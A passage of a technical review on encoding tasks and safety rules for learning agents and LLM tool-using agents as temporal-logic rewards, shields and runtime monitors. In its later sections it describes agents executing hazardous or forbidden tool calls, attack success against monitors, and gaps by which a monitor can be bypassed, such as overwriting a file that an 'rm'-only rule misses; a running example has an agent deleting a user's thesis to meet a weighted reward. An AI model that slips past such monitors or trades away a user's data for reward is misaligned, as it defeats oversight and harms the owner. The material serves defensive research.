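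Rewarding the agent at every step gives it more feedback, but ranks the careless run above the slow one. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a translation of this kind, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. For safety formulas, the translation adds a fixed reward of zero or less at every step after a violation. In this example, a reward of zero would leave the careless run ahead, while −1 would put it last. The designer must therefore still choose a number, even though the formula contains none.

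### Reward machines and counterfactual experience

A designer can also skip the formula and write the automaton directly. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a finite automaton that outputs a reward function in each state. A simpler version outputs a number on each transition. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls a formula "declarative" because it defines what should happen, and a reward machine "procedural" because it defines how to reward it.

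One of their examples is the coffee task, set in a small grid of rooms with decorations that break if the robot steps on them. The reward machine starts in state $u_0$ and moves to $u_1$ when the robot picks up coffee. From $u_1$, reaching the office ends the run with a reward of 1. Breaking a decoration ends the run with no reward.

Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning the agent usually can't see the reward function, even though someone had to program it. An agent with access to the machine can learn more from each step. For example, if the robot enters the office without coffee, an ordinary learner finds out only that the step earned nothing. An agent with the machine can also work out that the same step would have earned 1 if the robot had been carrying coffee.

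Their method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), adds all such cases to the training data. For every real step from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, it goes through all the machine's states. For each state $q$, it adds the experience of moving

$$(s,q) \longrightarrow (s',q') \quad \text{with reward } R_q(s,a,s')$$

where $q'$ is the state that the machine would have moved to from $q$, and $R_q$ is the machine's reward function in state $q$. These invented experiences are accurate because the machine's state has no effect on how the robot moves. For this reason, Toro Icarte and colleagues can prove that Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

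In their experiments, CRM learned faster than plain learning on the product, and it usually found the best policies. One task was to make a simulated running robot go back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. With CRM, the robot averaged nine laps by the end of training. With a hierarchical method, which learned a separate policy for each transition of the machine, it averaged about six. Each of those policies was trained only to complete its own transition, so the robot ran at full speed until it reached each point and then overshot.

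CRM takes more computation per step because it makes an update for every machine state. It also helps only when the agent sometimes does by accident what another machine state would reward. In a second task, the robot had to pass a chain of points and received its main reward only at the last one. CRM could not reinterpret a run that stopped halfway as one that reached the end. The hierarchical method did best, reaching the last point in under 90 steps, while CRM reached it in 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable.

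### Sparse rewards

The chain task shows the main practical weakness of derived rewards. A formula is true or false of the whole run, so an agent rewarded only for success may practise for a long time without receiving any reward.

One remedy, reward shaping, adds hints that provably leave the best policies unchanged. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that this holds if the extra reward has the form

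$$\gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state})$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero wherever a run can end. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential from the reward machine alone. They treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose what happens next, work out the value of each state, and use its negative. For the coffee machine with $\gamma = 0.9$, the potentials are −0.9 for $u_0$ and −1 for $u_1$. The robot then gets 0.09 for every step without coffee and 0.1 for every step with it.

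Under the shaped reward, breaking a decoration before fetching coffee earns 0.9, although the designer wanted to prevent it. Standing still forever also earns $0.09/(1-0.9) = 0.9$, so the two are still tied, as they were when both earned nothing, and delivering the coffee is still better than either. In the experiments, shaping helped Q-learning and CRM on grids but not in continuous environments.

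Another remedy is to give formulas degrees of truth, as some researchers do when combining several objectives. Adalat and Belardinelli build a monitor that stores the highest value so far for "eventually" and the lowest so far for "always", and rewards the agent with the formula's current value at every step. Suppose the truth of `disk_low` rises evenly from 0 when the disk is full to 1 at 90% use. At 95%, "eventually `disk_low`" has the value 0.5. Deleting the log raises it to 0.8, and deleting the video raises it to 1, so the agent learns from the first deletion that it is making progress. In their experiments, these monitors did at least as well as true-or-false ones, and better where the environment provided useful degrees of truth.

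Unlike potential-based shaping, however, a graded reward can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can either stop at 92% use or take a gamble that fully succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise destroys an unsaved file. Stopping earns 0.8 at every step and never satisfies the formula. The gamble earns 0.7 on average and satisfies the formula 70% of the time. Stopping is therefore the better policy under the graded reward but the worse one under the formula. An owner might well prefer stopping, but then the formula did not express what the owner wanted.

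Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use degrees of satisfaction more sparingly. They use signal temporal logic, which measures by how much a condition holds or fails, so "disk use is below 90%" scores −5 at 95% use and +2 at 88%. They keep the reward machine small and use thresholds on these scores to trigger its transitions.

A learner can also divide the formula into parts. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe an algorithm, DIRL, for a robot that must visit one of two corners of a warehouse before going to a target. An agent that learns one stage at a time may choose the nearer corner, even if a wall blocks the way from there to the target. DIRL builds a graph of the stages, learns a policy for each connection, estimates how often each policy succeeds, and looks for the path with the highest product of success probabilities. It does not guarantee an optimal policy, but on a robotic pick-and-place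 task it outperformed earlier methods with fewer than 400,000 samples.

### Adding objects

The automata described so far read propositions, which are true or false and have no internal structure. Researchers had combined reinforcement learning with first-order logic well before reward machines existed. In 2001, Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens introduced relational reinforcement learning, in which an agent described states with facts such as "block a is on block b" and learned rules with variables, which could carry over to a different number of blocks. The same year, Boutilier, Reiter and Price introduced first-order MDPs and showed how to compute values for whole classes of states, such as those with some box in Paris, without listing the boxes. Both approaches used logic to describe states and values, but the reward depended on the current situation rather than on the history.

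Recent work on temporal formulas has taken a step in the same direction. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to follow many formulas, including ones it has not encountered, by giving it a description of the current automaton state. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) also treats propositions as instances of predicates with parameters, so a policy that receives the parameters can generalise from the targets it trained on to others. Neither method needs quantifiers to generalise.

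Quantifiers become useful when a task involves every object of a kind at different times. For the task "visit all $m$ checkpoints", a propositional automaton has to track which checkpoints the agent has visited. It needs a separate memory state for each of the $2^m$ possible sets, because if one run has visited a checkpoint that another has missed, visiting everything the first run still lacks completes the task for the first but not for the second. With twenty checkpoints, it needs about a million states.

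### First-Order Reward Machines

*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) replaces those memory states with a single transition. In its First-Order Reward Machines, a label on a transition can be a proposition, a fact about a named object, or a predicate with a quantifier, such as `∃X.blue(X)` or `∀X.yellow(X)`. Designers can join these with "not", "and" and "or".

As the agent moves around a grid, the labelling function reports what is in its current cell, for example `yellow(o1)`. The machine stores these observations in a buffer and empties it whenever it changes state. The formula `∃X.blue(X)` is true if the latest observation includes a blue checkpoint, while `∀X.yellow(X)` is true once the buffer contains every yellow checkpoint, even if the agent saw them at different times. A machine for "visit all yellow checkpoints, then go to the goal" therefore needs only one transition for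 the checkpoints, however many there are.

This reading of "for all" corresponds to `∀f F backed_up(f)`, not to `F ∀f backed_up(f)`. With the backup tape that holds only one file, a transition labelled `∀f.backed_up(f)` would fire once each file had been on the tape at some point, even though two of the backups would no longer exist.

The language also allows a quantifier to apply to only one predicate at a time. The owner's rule for the disk task includes the condition "if the agent is deleting $f$, then $f$ has a backup", which uses two predicates, so the rule cannot be a label as it stands. A designer would have to add a predicate such as `deleting_unsaved(f)` to the labelling function and use `∃f.deleting_unsaved(f)` to detect a violation, which would put part of the rule back in code.

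Ardon and colleagues' system learns the machine from the agent's runs, so a person doesn't have to write it. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a set of logical rules that agrees with given examples. The system starts with a machine that has one state and no transitions, and the agent acts at random. When a run achieves the task, the system looks for the smallest machine that accepts that run and rejects the runs that did not achieve the task. If a later run contradicts the machine, the system adds that run to the examples and searches again. If the right machine is among those the search can consider, the system finds it after a finite number of these corrections.

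The search gets harder quickly. In the propositional version, with $n$ machine states, up to $k$ alternative transitions between each pair, and $p$ possible observations, the number of candidate rules for the labels is

$$(n-2)(n-1)\cdot k \cdot 2p$$

With 13 observations, a machine with five states and one transition per pair of states has 312 candidates, from which the learner has to choose the right combination. A machine with eight states and two transitions per pair has 2,184. Quantified labels add some candidates, but they reduce the number of states and transitions the machine needs.

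Ardon and colleagues tested this on three tasks in a grid with coloured checkpoints, using 12 random seeds and a one-hour limit on each search. The table gives the time the final search took.

| Task | First-order | Propositional |
|---|---|---|
| Visit both yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 1.0 s | 16.3 s |
| Visit any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, and never step on lava | 0.5 s | 0.6 s |
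| Visit any blue checkpoint, both yellow ones and number 7, in that order, then the goal | 12.8 s | timed out |

These results fit the explanation. In the lava task, the two kinds of machine have the same number of states, and the learners did about equally well. In the last task, the propositional machine needs two more states and twice as many transitions as the first-order one, and the learner never found it. But the grid for that task had only two checkpoints of each colour, so the experiment shows where propositional learning failed more clearly than it shows how well first-order learning scales.

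The quantified transition also does not remove the need for memory, because the agent must know which checkpoints it has already visited to decide where to go next. Ardon and colleagues therefore add one bit to the agent's state for each object that "for all" covers. With $m$ checkpoints, that makes $m$ bits and $2^m$ possible combinations, as many as the propositional machine had states. But the machine stays small enough to learn, and a neural network can treat the bits as related inputs instead of learning about each combination separately.

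The smaller machine is also easier to reuse. Ardon and colleagues assign a separate policy to each machine state. They reused the machine and policies for two yellow checkpoints on grids with four and six, retraining only the policy for visiting checkpoints and keeping the one for reaching the goal. This was much faster than training from scratch. When they retrained every policy, the gain with six checkpoints was marginal, so most of the benefit depended on knowing which policy didn't need retraining.

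Learning the machine helps less with the original problem of specifying the task. The system needs labels for which runs achieved the task, and in these experiments the simulator provided them, so someone had already programmed a test for success. The learned machine makes that test visible and reusable, but it can't correct a test that leaves out the thesis.

### LTLf modulo theories

Olivieri and colleagues leave the writing of the formula to a person. Their language, LTLf modulo theories, is the one in which `disk_low` became a statement about space and capacity. Such statements can also be about arrays or database records. The grammar has three layers:

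| Layer | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | constants, quantified variables, variables $v$ that change over time, their next values $\bigcirc v$, and functions of terms | `0.9 · capacity` |
| First-order statements | predicates of terms and their negations, with "and", "or", ∃ and ∀ | `used < 0.9 · capacity` |
| Temporal formulas | first-order statements, with "and", "or", "next" and "until" | `F (used < 0.9 · capacity)` |

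(The full grammar also has weak versions of "next", which make no demand at the last step.)

The lookahead operator $\bigcirc v$ refers to the value of $v$ at the next step. It makes the language so powerful that no procedure can always decide whether some trace satisfies a formula. The formula $\bigcirc v = v + 1$ describes a counter going up by one. With two counters, a test for zero and a few propositions for the current instruction, a formula can describe the run of any computer program. Deciding whether any finite trace satisfies "the program runs and then halts" would therefore solve the halting problem. When the underlying theory is decidable, a search will eventually find a satisfying trace if one exists, but it may go on forever if none does.

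Olivieri and colleagues remove the lookahead, so each first-order statement concerns a single moment and a program can replace it with a letter. For example, "space used is less than 0.9 times capacity" becomes $P$. The result is an ordinary LTLf formula over these letters, which the usual translation turns into an automaton. At every step of training, an SMT solver decides which letters are true, so it serves as a general labelling function. Undecidability can now come only from the first-order theory. Real arithmetic is decidable even with quantifiers, because a procedure can eliminate them.

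Without lookahead, a formula cannot directly compare two moments, so an owner cannot directly require that disk use never rise from one step to the next. A designer can get around this by storing the previous step's disk use in the state.

Quantifiers in this language apply only within a moment. The grammar allows "always, for every file", as in the owner's ban on unsafe deletions, but has no place for "for every file, eventually", which is the pattern that a First-Order Reward Machine handles with its buffer. There is also a technical catch. The interpretation of predicates stays fixed along the whole trace and only the variables change, so `backed_up` can't be an ordinary predicate. One solution is to use two arrays that change over time, $d$ for deletions and $b$ for backups:

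$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall f\,(d[f] = 1 \rightarrow b[f] = 1)$$

### Learning from failed runs

Writing the arithmetic into the formula also helps with sparse rewards. Hindsight experience replay takes a failed run and treats the state where it ended as the goal. A run meant to bring disk use below 90% that stopped at 92% becomes a successful example for the goal "below 93%". With enough such examples, a neural network can learn how to reach the real goal. The program needs a goal it can adjust, so this works with "disk use is below $c$", where it can change the constant $c$, but not with a single letter $P$ that stands for the whole condition.

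Olivieri and colleagues combine this method with CRM. CRM copies each run with other automaton states substituted, and hindsight replay then changes the goal in the original and in each copy. They tested the combination on a simulated car in a parking lot. The formula for the easiest task is

$$\mathsf{F}\big((x+0.2)^2 + (y+0.08)^2 < 0.03^2 \ \wedge\ \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{F}\,((x-a)^2 + (y-b)^2 < 0.03^2)\big)$$

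In the first task, the car must come within 0.03 of a checkpoint and later within 0.03 of the point $(a,b)$. The second task adds another checkpoint and allows the car to visit the two in either order. The third has one checkpoint but requires the car to end in a parking space at the right angle. The fourth requires the car to visit two checkpoints in either order and end in a parking space at the right angle.

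Over 20 runs of each method, plain learning on the product failed completely on the two tasks that required proper parking. CRM alone handled the extra checkpoint well but fell behind when the goal was hard to find. Hindsight replay alone was better at finding goals, but its overall results were mixed. On the fourth task, only the combination learned a successful policy. The researchers used training batches four times as large for that task, because the methods had learned nothing useful with the normal size. On a second set of tasks, with a simulated robot arm, the combination often learned faster, but no method was consistently best.

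These experiments support writing arithmetic into formulas, and they show that a derived reward may need a specially adapted learner. But none of the parking or arm formulas contains "for all" or "there exists". The experiments test the first-order language on numbers rather than objects, so they offer little evidence about a rule that must cover every file.

### Weights between formulas

A program can derive a reward from one formula without asking how much anything is worth. That changes when there are several. Adalat and Belardinelli attach a numerical weight to each formula, and Gómez Ruiz and colleagues run several reward machines side by side and add up their outputs:

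$$R_t = \sum_i w_i\, r_{i,t}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the payment from machine $i$ at step $t$, and $w_i$ is that machine's weight.

Suppose the disk owner splits the formula in two. One machine gives a reward of 10 when disk use drops below 90%, which ends the run, and the other subtracts $w$ when the agent deletes a file without a backup. If the discount is 0.9 and the safe route takes two steps, the agent prefers to delete the thesis whenever $w$ is less than 1, as it did with the hand-written reward. Keeping the formula whole removes the need to choose $w$, but then the agent has no reason to spare the thesis once it can no longer free the space safely.

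## The case for formulas as constraints that override the objective

On the third view, a formula rules out certain actions however much the agent would gain from them, and the agent uses a reward, a planner or a language model to choose among the actions that remain. If the formulas were weighted against each other instead, enough free disk space would make up for the loss of a thesis.

### Safety before the goal, tidiness after it

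Weld and Etzioni took this view in the paper that introduced the disk example. They considered giving the agent a utility function, but an agent that maximizes utility may have to examine every plan to find the best one. Their agent instead accepts any plan that achieves its goal without breaking a constraint. They conceded that such constraints are less expressive than utility functions.

Their agent is a planner, which works out a sequence of actions before it acts. Its user can impose two kinds of constraint. The stricter kind is `dont-disturb(C)`, where C is a formula whose variables stand for any object. A plan satisfies it if, for every step $j$ and every substitution $\theta$ of particular objects for the variables,

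$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

Here $W_0$ describes the world when the agent receives its command, $W_j$ describes it after the plan's $j$-th action, and ⊨ means that the formula follows from the description. Every ground instance of C that is true at the start must therefore stay true, but instances that are already false impose no requirement. For example, if the constraint is that a user's files are protected from other readers, and others can already read one file, the agent may leave that file as it is but must not expose another.

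For the disk task, the constraint is

`dont-disturb(written_to_tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

or: every file must be on tape or still on the disk. The owner's rule in the earlier sections applied only while the agent was deleting something. This constraint also stops the agent from overwriting a tape that holds the only copy of the thesis. It doesn't protect a file that appears after the command, however, because that file's instance was false at the start.

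The weaker kind, `restore(C)`, concerns only the state $W_n$ at the end of the plan, and it gives way to the user's goal $G$:

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta$$

With `restore(compressed(f))`, the agent may uncompress old mail to search it but must compress it again afterwards, unless the user asked for an uncompressed file, because the goal overrides `restore` constraints. But `dont-disturb` constraints override the goal, so if the tape drive is broken and only the thesis is left to delete, the agent refuses the command, as the owner would want.

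### The violation test and its four repairs

Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each `dont-disturb` constraint. This comparison returns the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. For example, if the constraint is P ∨ Q and the effect makes P false, it returns ¬Q. A result of "false" means no conflict is possible, and "true" means a conflict is certain.

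Suppose the planner considers the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes a file. The effect is that `paper.tex` is no longer a file, so the test returns "`paper.tex` is not on tape". The planner then has up to four repairs:

- **Disavow:** accept the action because its effect was already true at the start. This fails here because `paper.tex` exists.
- **Confront:** if the effect occurs only under some condition, add the goal of making that condition false first. This fails too, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally.
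- **Evade:** add the goal of making the returned condition false. The planner can do this by copying `paper.tex` to tape before deleting it.
- **Refuse:** drop the action and look for another way to free the space.

Each test takes time proportional to $e \cdot c$, where $e$ is the number of basic facts that the action changes and $c$ is the number of basic statements in the constraint when it is written in a standard form. In the example, $e = 1$ and $c = 2$. Finding a safe plan can still be slow. Refusals leave fewer plans to consider, but the safe plans may be longer, and if none exists the planner may never stop searching.

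### Constraints that cannot conflict

Any set of `dont-disturb` constraints is consistent because a plan that does nothing satisfies them all, so nobody has to check a new constraint against the existing ones. If the constraints instead required formulas to be true over some period, someone would have to check that the formulas could all be true together, which is undecidable for first-order formulas.

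This kind of consistency means only that the agent can obey all the constraints at once, not that they make sense. Weld and Etzioni allow even `dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x))`, and interpret it as a ban on changing whether any object has the property P. Taken literally, though, their definition means this constraint forbids nothing, since a contradiction is never true at the start. Their interpretation works only if the two halves count as separate constraints. Either way, an owner who writes a contradiction by mistake gets no warning.

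The planner also makes the strong assumptions that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that its actions have fully predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. If a tape drive fails 5% of the time, the plan "copy the thesis, then delete it" still passes the test, but it loses the thesis whenever the drive fails. Weld and Etzioni left weakening these assumptions as an open problem.

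### How a shield works

Shields relax the assumption that actions have predictable effects. A shield blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation of a safety formula. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) developed the idea for hardware designs and other systems that react to inputs, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to learning agents. The agent learns from an ordinary reward, while the shield enforces the formula.

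Building a shield takes five steps:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton with safe and unsafe states. This requires a safety formula, one whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. The "always" half of the disk formula qualifies, but "eventually disk use is below 90%" does not.
2. A designer supplies an abstract model of the surroundings, which records what the agent could observe after each action. The model needs no probabilities. It may include events that never happen, but it must include everything that can.
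3. The program combines the automaton and the model into a game. The agent chooses actions and the environment, treated as an opponent, chooses what happens. The agent wins if the automaton never enters an unsafe state.
4. The program works backwards from the unsafe states. It marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever.
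5. In each state, the shield allows only the actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a tank that holds 100 litres of hot water. The agent opens and closes a valve to try to save energy, without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

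The game for this tank has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. When the water gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since 3 litres could drain away while the valve is closed. A rule based only on the present level would act too late.

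A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from (pre-shielding) or replace the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe (post-shielding). After a replacement, the learning algorithm needs a reward for the agent's original choice, which was never carried out. It can penalize that choice or assign it the reward for the replacement, but neither method guarantees that the trained policy will avoid unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training.

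Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no run violates the formula, during training or afterwards, whatever the learning algorithm does, provided that the model covers everything the real environment can do and the run starts in the winning region. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation whatever the agent did next.

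In the disk example, the model would allow a backup to succeed or fail, and the shield would detect which happened. The shield would stop the agent from deleting the thesis until the copy was on tape. This wouldn't require knowing the 5% failure rate, and if the drive never worked, the agent could safely wait forever.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, adds that algorithms that converge on an MDP still converge behind a fixed shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. The review also explains why shields have trouble with requirements that something eventually happen. A shield can stop a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination, but to ensure that the drone arrives, the shield may have to take over the flying. Deciding when to take over is hard,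 since the drone might have arrived without help.

### Allowing some risk

A worst-case shield treats likely and unlikely events alike. If an erratic aircraft could hit the drone whatever the drone does, no action is safe and no shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also describe probabilistic shields, which allow an action if the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps is at most $\varepsilon$. The horizon $h$ matters because an event with a small fixed chance of happening at each step will almost certainly happen eventually.

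The limit applies to each decision, not to the whole run. In an example from the review, an agent takes four steps, and at each step it can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could choose the harmless one from then on. If the agent takes the risk all four times, the chance of disaster is $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$. This shield therefore would not let an owner cap the total risk to the thesis.

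A shield could also count the risks that the agent has already taken, but such shields tend to be overcautious and hard to compute. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Le Court and colleagues (2025) instead add information to the agent's state. They prove a strict guarantee on the probability of avoiding unsafe states, both in training and in use, when the safety-relevant part of the MDP is known.

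Könighofer and colleagues tested probabilistic shields on a simulated drone that delivered a package among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. With no risk allowed ($\varepsilon = 0$), the drone took a long detour and earned less reward. With risk limits of 3% and 5% over 20 steps, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. In this small example, these limits overrode the reward but also helped the drone learn faster and earn more reward than it did with either zero risk or no shield.

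According to the review, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. In the disk example, each file has four possible situations, so 15 files give about a billion states and 20 files about a trillion. But the owner's rule applies to each file separately, so a shield could solve one four-state game and reuse the solution for every file. This structure is easier to see in a quantified rule than in a list of its ground instances. Reusing the solution would fail if safety depended on how the files interact, for example by competing for space on the tape.

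*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) points out that robots need safety formulas over continuous states and actions. One approach in the review builds shields from LTL modulo theories, a language closely related to the one Olivieri and colleagues use for rewards.

### Checking a language model's tool calls

An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, which are functions that read or change things such as files, databases and bookings. Nobody can write out a complete game for such an agent, so researchers instead place a monitor between the agent and its tools to check each proposed call against a set of rules before it runs.

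Telling the agent the rules is a simpler approach, but *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that it reduces violations while leaving substantial errors. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues for enforcement independent of the agent, so that the agent cannot bypass it.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response. One rule, triggered by a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member and asks the user to confirm if not. Rules can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or have the language model reconsider. The conditions are calls to ordinary program code, so the rules have no quantifiers of their own.

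Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a simulated household robot. Without the rules, the robot carried out 79% of the hazardous instructions that involved breaking or dropping things, and smaller shares in most other hazard categories. With the rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took about a millisecond for the robot and three milliseconds for an agent that wrote code.

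Rules written by a language model were less reliable. Given examples, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules that caught 87% of risky programs. Some of its rules protected only the configuration files that appeared in the examples. Another rule banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant.

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, have a language model extract temporal-logic rules from policy documents. Because some of the extracted rules are inaccurate, treating them all as absolute would block too many harmless actions. Each rule $r$ therefore gets a learned weight $\theta_r$, and the probability of a situation is proportional to

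$$\exp \sum_r \theta_r\,[\text{the situation satisfies } r]$$

The system allows an action if the situation with the action is sufficiently probable compared with the situation without it.

With these weights, one rule can again be traded off against another. Suppose a rule against deleting unsaved files has weight 2, a rule requiring the agent to free space on a full disk has weight 3, and only the thesis is left to delete. Deleting it satisfies the heavier rule and gets a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^2) \approx 0.73$, so the deletion may go ahead. In tests on web agents, ShieldAgent detected 90.1% of rule violations with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. It may be a good filter, but it does not guarantee that a constraint always holds. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that ShieldAgent also relies on a language model during enforcement.

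### Quantified rules over past calls

More recent systems return to strict rules. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, write rules as first-order formulas over the record of an agent's tool calls. For an airline's service agent, one rule requires every cancellation to follow a check, on the same reservation, that confirmed no flight had been flown. The same pattern for the disk would be

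$$\forall d{:}\textit{Delete}\;\exists b{:}\textit{Backup}\;\,\big(b \prec d \,\wedge\, b.\textit{file} = d.\textit{file} \,\wedge\, b.\textit{result} = \textit{ok}\big)$$

or: every deletion comes after a successful backup of the same file. This formula quantifies over events, so it covers a file that the owner creates tomorrow. But it has a gap. With the one-file tape, an agent that backs up the thesis and then the log may still delete the thesis.

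The language used in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) can close the gap. Its operators refer to past events, and one of them, "since", can require that nothing has overwritten the copy since the backup. Each operator can be limited to events that concern the same resource, which serves the same purpose as the variable $f$. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies how to check recorded tool calls with metric first-order temporal logic, which adds time limits to quantified temporal formulas.

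Soteria also has the agent write a plan before it acts. A program verifier checks that every path through the plan satisfies the rules, and a monitor then checks each call in case the agent departs from the plan. He et al. tested it on 207 tasks with four language models. The table gives the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Tasks | Completed without a guard | Of all tasks, completed without a guard or a violation | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, without and with |
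|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| Retail service | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

Soteria had no violations with any of the four models, whereas AgentSpec and the other methods compared followed all the rules in at most 93% of tasks. This result is less surprising than it looks, because the monitor blocks exactly the calls that count as violations. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The gain in completed service tasks is stronger evidence, since nothing in the design guaranteed it. On the file tasks, the agent completed fewer tasks overall with Soteria than without it, but it completed more without breaking a rule.

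The guarantee comes from the monitor. On the airline tasks, two smaller models with verified plans but no monitor followed all the rules in 80% and 58% of cases. With the monitor, both reached 100%.

### Proving the checker correct

Sankar and colleagues wrote their monitor in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. They proved that the monitor allows a call only if the call satisfies the policy's formal meaning. If information that a rule needs is missing, the monitor blocks the call, so a failed lookup does not count as finding no problem.

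Five Qwen language models were tested on simulated customer service. Without the monitor, the models executed at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of 1,390 runs, and with it they executed none. When the monitor only reported that it had blocked a call, task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, which was not significantly different from 72.7%.

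Sankar and colleagues also try to correct blocked calls automatically, much like the 1994 repairs. Their program searches for a small change to the call and proves that the policy allows the result. It found such a change for 88 of the 252 calls that the monitor had blocked because of their arguments, typically one that sent a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search on recorded calls, so the agents never received these corrections. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a shield that provides feedback to the language model during the task, using temporal requirements and an SMT solver's checks on each call's arguments.

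On a test of resistance to malicious instructions, the monitor reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents had permission only to read data, so their success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. On the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes to data, legitimate success stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The monitor also cannot prevent harm in the text of a reply, such as wrong medical advice, because that harm involves no tool call.

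The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the dominant language for specifying LLM agents. It objects that in standard temporal logic a system either satisfies a property or doesn't, whereas the safety of an unpredictable language model is a matter of probability. This is a good reason not to expect certainty about what the model will propose, but a monitor can still guarantee which calls it lets through if its rules and information are right.

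### If the model is wrong

The main objection to shields is that they rely too heavily on the model being accurate. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield's guarantee is always relative to its model. If the model omits something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the game counts any observation that the model excludes as a win for the agent, so from then on the shield allows every action. If the water tank's supply could deliver 3 litres per second instead of the 2 assumed in the model, the shield would let the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow before the valve was allowed to close.

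One reply is that the model can be much simpler than the world. It can leave out the reward, the probabilities and everything else that doesn't affect safety, as the tank's model leaves out the heater. A designer who is unsure about the inflow can assume a wider range. The shield then forbids more actions than necessary, but its guarantee still holds.

Even with an imperfect model, the proven guarantee holds for as long as the surroundings behave as the model allows. If the system detects that they have departed from the model, it could switch to a fallback such as braking or landing, but this helps only if it detects the departure before the damage is done.

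The model could also be learned from observation. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) applies the same game to environments whose workings the designer cannot see. But a model inferred from past runs can miss a danger that has not yet occurred, so safety is no longer guaranteed from the first step.

Monitors for tool calls do not need to predict the future, but they do need accurate information about the present. Sankar and colleagues prove their guarantee under the assumption that the monitor receives an accurate description of the database and that every call with consequences passes through the monitor. A rule that matches only the command `rm` would not detect an agent overwriting the thesis with an empty file. On the test with malicious instructions, 13% of the calls that the monitor blocked used tools whose effects it could not determine,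 such as general shell commands. Blocking all such calls is safe but rules out much of what makes a software agent useful.

The rules can also be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses logical rules to control tool calls, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and calls for testing rules on scenarios that other people have written. In Sankar and colleagues' results, a language model that judged runs against the original written policy flagged 6.5% of them even with the monitor and its hints in place, compared with 9.7% without the monitor. Some of these flags were the judge's mistakes, but others involved requirements that nobody had formalised or incorrect records of customer consent. Giving the formula strict priority does not help when the formula omits a requirement or a predicate is misjudged. When a designer has data about the environment but no trusted model of it,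 a statistical constraint with a stated confidence may be a better fit than a shield.

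## The case for statistical constraints with a stated confidence

A doctor who wants to improve an insulin pump may have months of a patient's blood-sugar readings but no complete model of that patient's metabolism. Philip Thomas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and his colleagues think that in such cases a learning algorithm can guarantee safety only with some probability. They still give constraints priority over the objective, but each constraint limits a number that the algorithm estimates from data. The user states the confidence with which each constraint must hold.

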